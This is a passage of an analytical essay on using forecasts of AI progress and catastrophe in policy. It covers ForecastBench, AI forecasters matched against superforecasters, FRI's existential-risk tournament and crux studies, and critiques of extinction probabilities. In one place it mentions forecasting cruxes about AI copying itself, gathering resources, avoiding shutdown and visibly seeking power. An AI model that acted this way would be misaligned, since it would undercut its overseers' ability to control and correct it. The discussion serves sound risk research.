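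A small test is consistent with this. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) asked ten people 24 questions about the future of a simulated strategy game. Pooling their forecasts reduced the error score from 0.171 for the average person to 0.154 for the group. But someone who knew nothing and spread the probability evenly over the possible answers would have scored 0.152. Pooling removed some noise but couldn't supply knowledge that none of the ten had.

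Evidence from AI forecasters suggests that the quality of forecasters matters more than how many there are. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that, in a summer 2026 contest on Metaculus, a team of the ten best bots finished 0.26 points a question behind ten professional forecasters, while a team of all 274 bots finished 12.08 points behind. Many bots probably run on the same few language models and so make the same errors, so a crowd of people might gain more from size than the bots did.

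For an official judging a forecast, the number of forecasters matters a great deal up to about ten but is a poor guide beyond that. A published forecast should always give this number and the range of answers.

### Paying people, or asking machines

The usual response to a small pool of forecasters is to pay people to forecast. Rosenberg thinks paying experts and good forecasters directly often works better than a market for long-range questions and unlikely events. But it is slow and expensive. In the study by Karger and colleagues, eight hours each from 121 experts and 38 superforecasters comes to about $115,000 in fees at the published rates, not counting the work of writing questions and analysing results. A ministry that needs to compare twelve versions of a bill within days can't use this method.

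Rosenberg expects AI to make good forecasts more than 100 times cheaper. AI systems can also answer long lists of conditional questions that would bore people. The main test of their accuracy is ForecastBench, which FRI runs. Its questions are about events that haven't happened yet. "Dataset" questions come from public data series, such as economic statistics and share prices. "Market" questions come from forecasting sites and more often need judgement about one-off events.

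The results changed quickly in 2026. In February, the median superforecaster on an FRI panel expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score by 2028, according to *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). That spring the superforecasters still led on market questions, with a Brier score of about 0.039 against 0.059 for the best AI system, according to *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026). Both sources are from Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work.

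By July the superforecasters' lead had nearly disappeared. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions, and 17 entries were ahead of the superforecasters on a preliminary ranking that uses only dataset questions. The superforecasters' median was still first overall on the main ranking that month, with an index score of 69.3, according to Lightning Rod Labs' *AI reaches human superforecaster range*.

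"Parity" between AI systems and superforecasters needs some care, because the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) last collected superforecasters' answers in 2024, on different questions, and adjusts for difficulty to compare them with today's systems. FRI says this adjustment becomes less reliable with time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. A reader of FRI's *How well can large language models predict the future* objected that comparing one model with the median of a whole group is unfair to the model. This objection matters less for Cassi's system, which combines several models.

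Head-to-head contests avoid the problem of old answers, and they also show AI systems and the best human forecasters nearly tied. An AI system won Metaculus' seasonal cup for the first time on 5 September 2026, and other AI systems came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In the contest Wilson describes, the professionals led by 0.26 points, down from 20 a year earlier, and the lead was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

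A more serious objection is that many of these systems had a market price to start from. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that by 11 August, 442 ForecastBench entrants had done worse on market questions than the price they were given. After allowing for the number of entrants tested, none had beaten it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Traders' profits suggest otherwise. The Hindustan Times article reports that a developer at the forecasting company Preseen turned $35 into $1.94m on the betting site Kalshi in seven months, which would be hard to do by copying prices. But it was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, and returns that exceptional usually owe something to luck.

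ForecastBench shows that AI systems can match very good human forecasters on questions that many others are already forecasting. It gives less assurance about the questions an official would most want to ask, such as what effect an AI law would have, because those usually have no market price for the systems to copy.

### Can AI answer conditional questions?

There is little evidence on how well AI systems answer conditional questions, and it is not very encouraging. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports, from conversations at FRI, that FRI tested AI systems on such questions in about late 2025. The systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions, apparently because they didn't fully understand the task. The experts at FRI expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters. They were preparing a benchmark to measure the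 gap.

AI could make the first remedy for selection effects practical. Ten yes-or-no circumstances have 1,024 combinations. At a minute each, a person would need 17 hours to forecast them all for one policy, while an AI system could do it at a higher running cost. Someone could then compare forecasts that differ only in whether the law passes. At least one company does something like this, according to Astral Codex Ten, but nobody has studied how well it works. The method would also depend on the system choosing the right ten circumstances.

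ForecastBench-Sim tries to test such forecasts using Freeciv, a free strategy game in the style of Civilization. Lee and colleagues give a forecaster a report on the game at turn 60. They then copy the saved game, change one thing, such as a civilisation's form of government, and let the game run on. This gives a correct answer for each choice, which is never available in the real world.

In the first trials, nine language models were told of a change to a game and forecast what would follow. All nine came closer to the outcome than they had without that information, but the gains were small, between 0.013 and 0.062. In a control test on one model, Claude Opus 4.5, the Brier score was about 0.17 with no condition or an empty one, but 0.36 when the condition was a change of government, which is worse than answering 50% to everything. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that the model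 responds to the content of the condition and not just to the word "if". It may also mean that the model overreacts. The researchers present the trials as demonstrations, and the game's computer players follow fixed rules, unlike ministers and rival companies.

AI systems are also not yet good at choosing what to ask. For CruxBench, Dai and colleagues gave eight models 293 questions from Polymarket and had each model propose an event, due within 30 days, whose result should change the forecast. They then measured how far the price moved when the result came out. FRI used the same measure, the value of information, for its conditional trees, but relied on interviews instead of market prices. Picking moments at random scored almost as well as three of the strongest models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and its score could not be distinguished from those of the weaker models. Scores rose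 closely with general ability, so newer models may do better. For now, AI systems are worse at writing questions than at answering them, which is a risk for a ministry that uses one for both.

### How much accuracy a decision needs

Better forecasters may not matter much to the people who receive their forecasts. The Founders Pledge grant investigator who answered Abramovitch, writing in a personal capacity, knew of no consequential institution, except in finance, that would respond differently to a forecast of 63% than to one of 65%. The investigator, who is a superforecaster, concluded that paying for even finer calibration is probably not worthwhile, and noted that good human forecasters would earn much more if such precision were useful. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute made much the same point about forecasts of 70% and 80%.

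This is persuasive for a single forecast in the middle of the scale, where a two-point difference changes a decision only if it moves the forecast past the level at which somebody would act. It is less persuasive when two forecasts are compared. In the earlier example, a delay became worthwhile for the regulator once it cut the risk by two points, the gap between 65% with a release and 63% with a delay. But the forecasters' errors are likely to be larger than that gap, so the regulator can't act on it with any confidence.

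Most forecasts of AI catastrophes are close to zero, where a difference of two percentage points is large. Going from 1% to 3% triples the risk. Showing that a forecaster can tell a 1% risk from a 3% risk takes a long record. Out of 300 events with a 1% chance, about three would happen, and out of 300 with a 3% chance, about nine. Nobody has 300 comparable releases of dangerous AI models to count, so regulators have to judge such forecasts largely by the reasons given for them.

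## Distrust of the forecasters' assumptions

The reasoning behind a forecast starts from a prior, the probability the forecaster held before weighing new evidence. Bayes' theorem shows where the prior enters a conditional forecast:

P(outcome | condition) = P(outcome) × P(condition | outcome) / P(condition)

All three quantities on the right are the forecaster's opinions. The first is the baseline forecast, and the other two determine how far the condition moves it. Since P(condition | outcome) can't exceed 1, the condition can multiply the baseline by at most 1 / P(condition). That limit is 1.25 for a forecaster who thinks the condition is 80% likely and 100 for one who thinks it is 1% likely.

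Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, describes two people who disagree about AI. One puts the risk of an existential catastrophe at one in a million and the other at 10%. Both would raise their estimates if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. The first, who gives such an attack a 1% chance, would go to one in a thousand. The second, who gives it an 80% chance, would go to 10.2%. An official who asked both for the risk after an attack would get answers about a hundredfold apart, though they agree that the attack would raise the risk.

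The first person's numbers also break the rule above, since a 1% event can raise a one-in-a-million risk to one in 10,000 at most. Hickman, who worked at Metaculus and before that at FRI, was only illustrating a point. But if a professional can make this mistake, an official is unlikely to notice when a panel makes it.

Forecasts of a policy's effect also depend on the forecaster's prior. If one person puts the risk at 10% and another at 0.0001%, and both think a safeguard would halve it, the first expects a reduction of 5 percentage points and the second expects 0.00005. They would still disagree about whether to pay for the safeguard.

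Critics distrust forecasters' starting assumptions for opposite reasons. Some suspect that forecasters overrate the danger of AI because many have ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much AI safety research. Others think superforecasters underrate AI because they expect the world to change slowly, and Joe Carlsmith doubted the superforecasters who reviewed his report partly for this reason. Both suspicions are easier to find among people who argue about forecasts than among officials, who more often told interviewers that they had no use for probabilities or didn't know how accurate the forecasts were.

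### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran this tournament from June to October 2022 to find out whether people with opposing views could persuade each other. FRI counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts among the 169 participants. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, reverses the two numbers, but her own tables include answers from 88 superforecasters, more than the 80 she reports.

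Participants forecast alone and then in teams, revising their numbers and explaining their reasons over four stages. FRI paid prizes for good written arguments. For questions beyond 2030, which nobody could score in time, it used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predicted the other superforecasters' and experts' forecasts and earned more for predicting them well. This encourages honest effort if hard work brings people closer to the truth and nobody has a better way to guess the others' answers.

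The medians below are for AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years ("catastrophe") and for AI reducing humanity to fewer than 5,000 people ("extinction"). About 30 AI experts answered.

| By | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, AI experts | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 0.03% | 1.1% |
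| 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |

Four months of discussion hardly moved either side. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if participants were methodically weighing evidence, but less so if people look for confirmation once events are unlikely to embarrass them. The participants most worried about AI did make extreme forecasts only for the distant future, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), who were all involved in FRI's work, had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, three months before the tournament, that the format is poorly suited to questions about extinction because feedback on accuracy is slow.

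The participants who were best at predicting others' answers gave lower estimates of risk. Among experts, the top fifth put extinction by 2100 at 0.24% instead of 3%. The top fifth was only five people, so this is weak support for the sceptics. Superforecasters also scored higher because they were good at predicting other superforecasters, a small social group whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

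A survey after the tournament asked for conditional forecasts. Among respondents, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% on the assumption that AGI arrives by 2070, and the experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. The assumption reduced the experts' figure only from nine times the superforecasters' to six times, so most of the disagreement was about what AGI would do rather than when it would arrive.

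Even so, both groups gave AI the largest share when asked to divide an extra $10,000, or 100 new researchers, among the threats to humanity. The one exception was a question about how to divide $50bn in a world that spent nothing on these threats, where the superforecasters ended up putting nuclear weapons first. A foundation deciding which cause should get its next grant could therefore have ignored the dispute about probabilities.

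### The search for cruxes

In April and May 2023 FRI tried again with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call the two camps "skeptical" and "concerned" in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were all domain experts, referred by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by the wider effective altruism community. A critic could fairly say that the movement picked the concerned side. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, against 31 for the concerned group.

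The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%, but persuasion did not account for the whole drop. Three of the six who lowered their forecasts said they did so because politicians and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release.

Participants spent much of their time looking for cruxes that could be settled by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. For the median pair of participants, one from each camp, learning the answer would on average narrow the gap between their forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by 5%. Commonly debated topics, such as AI's near-term economic effects and progress in many of its abilities, were even weaker cruxes.

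Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of a fairly informative question for each camp. A concerned person who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% might lower it to 6.2% if an event that was 20% likely happened. A sceptic who starts at 1% might go up to 3.4% after a different event, also 20% likely. If both events happened, the concerned person would still think catastrophe nearly twice as likely as the sceptic did. The two camps also wanted different evidence. The sceptics' best questions were about lethal technologies and AI visibly seeking power, while the concerned group's were about progress in making AI do what people intend.

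Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both camps gave powerful AI roughly a 90% chance of arriving by 2100. They also gave similar chances of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned. But the median sceptic gave 2450 as the year AI would replace humans as the main force shaping events, while the median concerned participant gave 2045.

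The two groups disagreed because they had different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group began with the observation that more intelligent species, above all humans, have often wiped out less intelligent ones, and it gave more weight to arguments with many steps.

When the Forecasting Research Institute announced these results, readers disagreed about whom to trust. One thought that an argument that fails to persuade clever people with good forecasting records is probably not good enough. Another replied that anyone predicting a break with history has to argue in steps, because precedent is against them. That explains why the argument has steps but doesn't make it more reliable. A third reader noticed that the concerned group's own summary began by saying that survival requires many things to go right, a point missing from the sceptics'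 summary of their view. If so, each group thought the other's conclusion depended on a long chain of steps.

Rosenberg and Karger later published the study as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025) in the journal *Risk Analysis*. Perhaps the most useful remark for policymakers came from a sceptic, who said that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying calls for the same response as a 25% chance, because both are "too damn high".

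### The record since 2022

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Four of those were about AI tests, and the Forecasting Research Institute published the probability each group had given to what happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
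| QuALITY (reading long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. All four surprises came from language models improving faster than people expected. Treated as one surprise, they favour the experts by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1, but that assumes the surprises were independent.

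The experts did worse on climate technology. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend, but the median forecast was much more accurate than individual forecasts.

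FRI had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run forecasts to believe. It found no significant correlation between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their estimates of any long-term risk, so the accuracy record doesn't help readers choose a prior.

FRI now has a better source of evidence, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It surveys experts, superforecasters and the public every month, and FRI recruited 339 experts for it (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In a survey that closed in December 2025, the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon afterwards. FRI concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

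A reader pointed out that the test had 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four leading models had solved one each, covering three different problems in total. On that count, the number of problems solved by AI as a whole rose from three to five, still well beyond what the median expert expected for 2026.

The same thing happened in spring 2026, when a survey asked experts and superforecasters to predict the longest software task, measured in a skilled person's time, that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. Their medians were 3.4 and 3.5 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model on 8 May, before the survey closed.

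Superforecasters no longer seem to expect slower AI progress than experts do. They expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030. Their median date for AGI, assuming it comes this century, was 2047, compared with the experts' 2050. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, they also raised their estimates of AI's importance by about twice as much as the experts did. Someone who dismisses a 2026 panel because superforecasters were too sceptical in 2022 may be adjusting for an error that the superforecasters have already corrected.

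### From benchmarks to policy effects

An accurate forecast of a test score is weak evidence that the same person can forecast what a law would do. The effect of a law on AI depends on how capable AI becomes, how that capability turns into harm, and how much the law interferes. Benchmark questions only test whether someone can forecast the first of these. In FRI's work on epidemics, forecasters expected AI's result on a virology test to come years later than it did, and then overestimated how much AI would help beginners in a laboratory.

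Hickman argues that people whom AI keeps surprising deserve less trust when they call it hype. That is reasonable for claims about how fast AI will progress. But a conditional forecast that assumes rapid progress doesn't require the forecaster to predict its speed, which forecasters have done badly. The forecaster still has to predict whether AI's abilities would lead to harm, and almost nobody has a record on that. So a forecaster's record on benchmarks, good or bad, matters less for judging a conditional forecast than a baseline one.

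The Forecasting Research Institute's forecasts of AI catastrophe have depended about as much on whom it asked as on how fast AI was assumed to progress. In its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert on its LEAP panel put the chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and at 10% if it progresses rapidly. In the 2022 tournament, on nearly the same question but with no assumption about AI progress, superforecasters said 2.13% and AI experts 12%.

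### The argument against using extinction probabilities

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, then his doctoral student, reject such probabilities as a basis for government action. Their first argument is that a government can legitimately restrict people's freedom only if it justifies the restriction in terms that reasonable people can't simply reject, and a probability that nobody can explain doesn't meet that standard.

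They see only three ways to justify a probability. An insurer can estimate risk from past accidents, but nothing like extinction by AI has happened before. An astronomer can estimate the risk of a large asteroid impact by combining a physical model with records of small ones, but nobody has a comparable model of AI. That leaves personal judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, the AI expert at the 75th percentile put the risk of extinction by AI at 12%, at least 100 times the estimate of the superforecaster at the 25th percentile.

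They argue that a good record doesn't make such judgements reliable, because scoring barely penalises people who exaggerate tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, except that one never gives a probability below 1%. To be 95% sure of telling which was better, you would need about a hundred million forecasts from each with the log score, or about a trillion with the Brier score.

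Those totals assume that the two forecasters answer different questions and that the probabilities cover the whole range from 0 to 100%. If both answered the same questions, all about events with less than a 1% chance, a little over a thousand questions would be enough with the log score. That is still far too many for extinction, but a large research project could collect that many about events that happen in many places every year, such as outbreaks or power grid failures.

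Narayanan and Kapoor also think forecasts of AI extinction are probably too high. They argue that people worried about AI are more likely to become AI safety researchers or forecasters, and that there is little evidence to change their minds afterwards. They think the log score also raises forecasts, because someone unsure of a small risk does best by reporting a figure towards the high end of their range. Suppose a forecaster thinks 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% are equally likely to be right. The best figure to report is the average, 0.37%, though the middle value is 0.1%. But 0.37% is also the correct figure for calculating expected harm, so this isn't really a bias.

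The Doom Debates podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy* (2024) accused them of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian reasoning. The accusation is overstated, since they accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events and object to how governments use those probabilities.

Hickman gives a better answer to Narayanan and Kapoor, who claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk and that some policies are sound across a range of risk estimates. She asks how much the risk would increase and what the range is. A policy can't be called sound across a range that nobody has stated. She also defends forecasts that change over time. Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021 and 70% by 11 February 2022, while published articles still disagreed about whether it would happen. This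 is a fair defence of forecasting wars, but a weaker defence of forecasting human extinction, which has no precedent.

A reader of the essay made a related objection, that uncertainty should also stop its writers from being sure that restrictions would do harm. The essay had already answered this by placing the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit freedom. Someone who thinks AI companies are imposing a risk on everyone else would place the burden differently, and no forecast can settle where it belongs.

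### How far the argument reaches

Narayanan and Kapoor make a narrower claim than the title suggests. They say forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers, which covers a foundation's grants and a developer's capability thresholds. They also accept forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, where skill can be measured, and Narayanan went on to co-write *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP). They complain that questions about milestones are often too narrow or too vague, a problem LEAP has already had. Its experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system by 2030. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models came days after the survey closed, but FRI decided that it did not count because the models had already been released.

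The argument is weaker for LEAP's forecasts of cybercrime losses, because sceptics can check them against the losses that people report to the FBI, which it publishes. These rose from $10.3bn in 2022 to nearly $21bn in 2025. The median expert expected $46bn in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70bn if it progresses rapidly. The forecasts for 2026 and 2028 will give early evidence of accuracy. Sceptics can also check the assumptions against the past trend. If losses kept doubling every three years, they would reach about $84bn by 2031, more than the experts expected even with rapid progress. Simple trends beat individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament, which is a reason to think $70bn may be too low.

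Forecasts of epidemics are in between. FRI's baseline is 0.3% a year, and Narayanan and Kapoor say that at such low probabilities a track record can hardly distinguish careful forecasters from alarmed ones. Their point about legitimacy also applies, because FRI's most reassuring forecast assumes that developers keep the weights of the most capable models private. They give restricting open models as an example of a policy that heavily burdens some people, who are entitled to ask for more justification than a panel's median forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably ask for less justification for a rule on screening DNA orders, which burdens fewer people, and less heavily.

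Another reader of their essay argued that the risk from an asteroid has an obvious meaning if nobody acts, but the risk from AI does not, because companies make their systems more controllable as a normal part of building a product. A single baseline probability of doom therefore leaves unclear how much safety effort it assumes. Two conditional forecasts that differ only in whether a specific law passes avoid this problem, provided that forecasters imagine the same world apart from the law.

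An official can sometimes use such a pair without accepting the forecasters' prior. In the earlier example, a delay costing $100m cut the chance of a $5bn incident from 5% to 1%. Someone who doubts the 5% but believes that a delay removes four fifths of the risk only has to decide whether the risk is above 2.5%, because 0.8 × 2.5% × $5bn is $100m. People who put it at 3% and at 20% would both order the delay. Forecasters could publish this break-even figure next to their own numbers, so that officials don't argue about priors when the decision doesn't depend on them. The figure is less useful when the reason for a low prior also changes how much the policy would help. A person who thinks incidents are rare because companies catch most faults themselves will also expect a delay to remove a smaller share of the risk, and would need a higher break-even figure.
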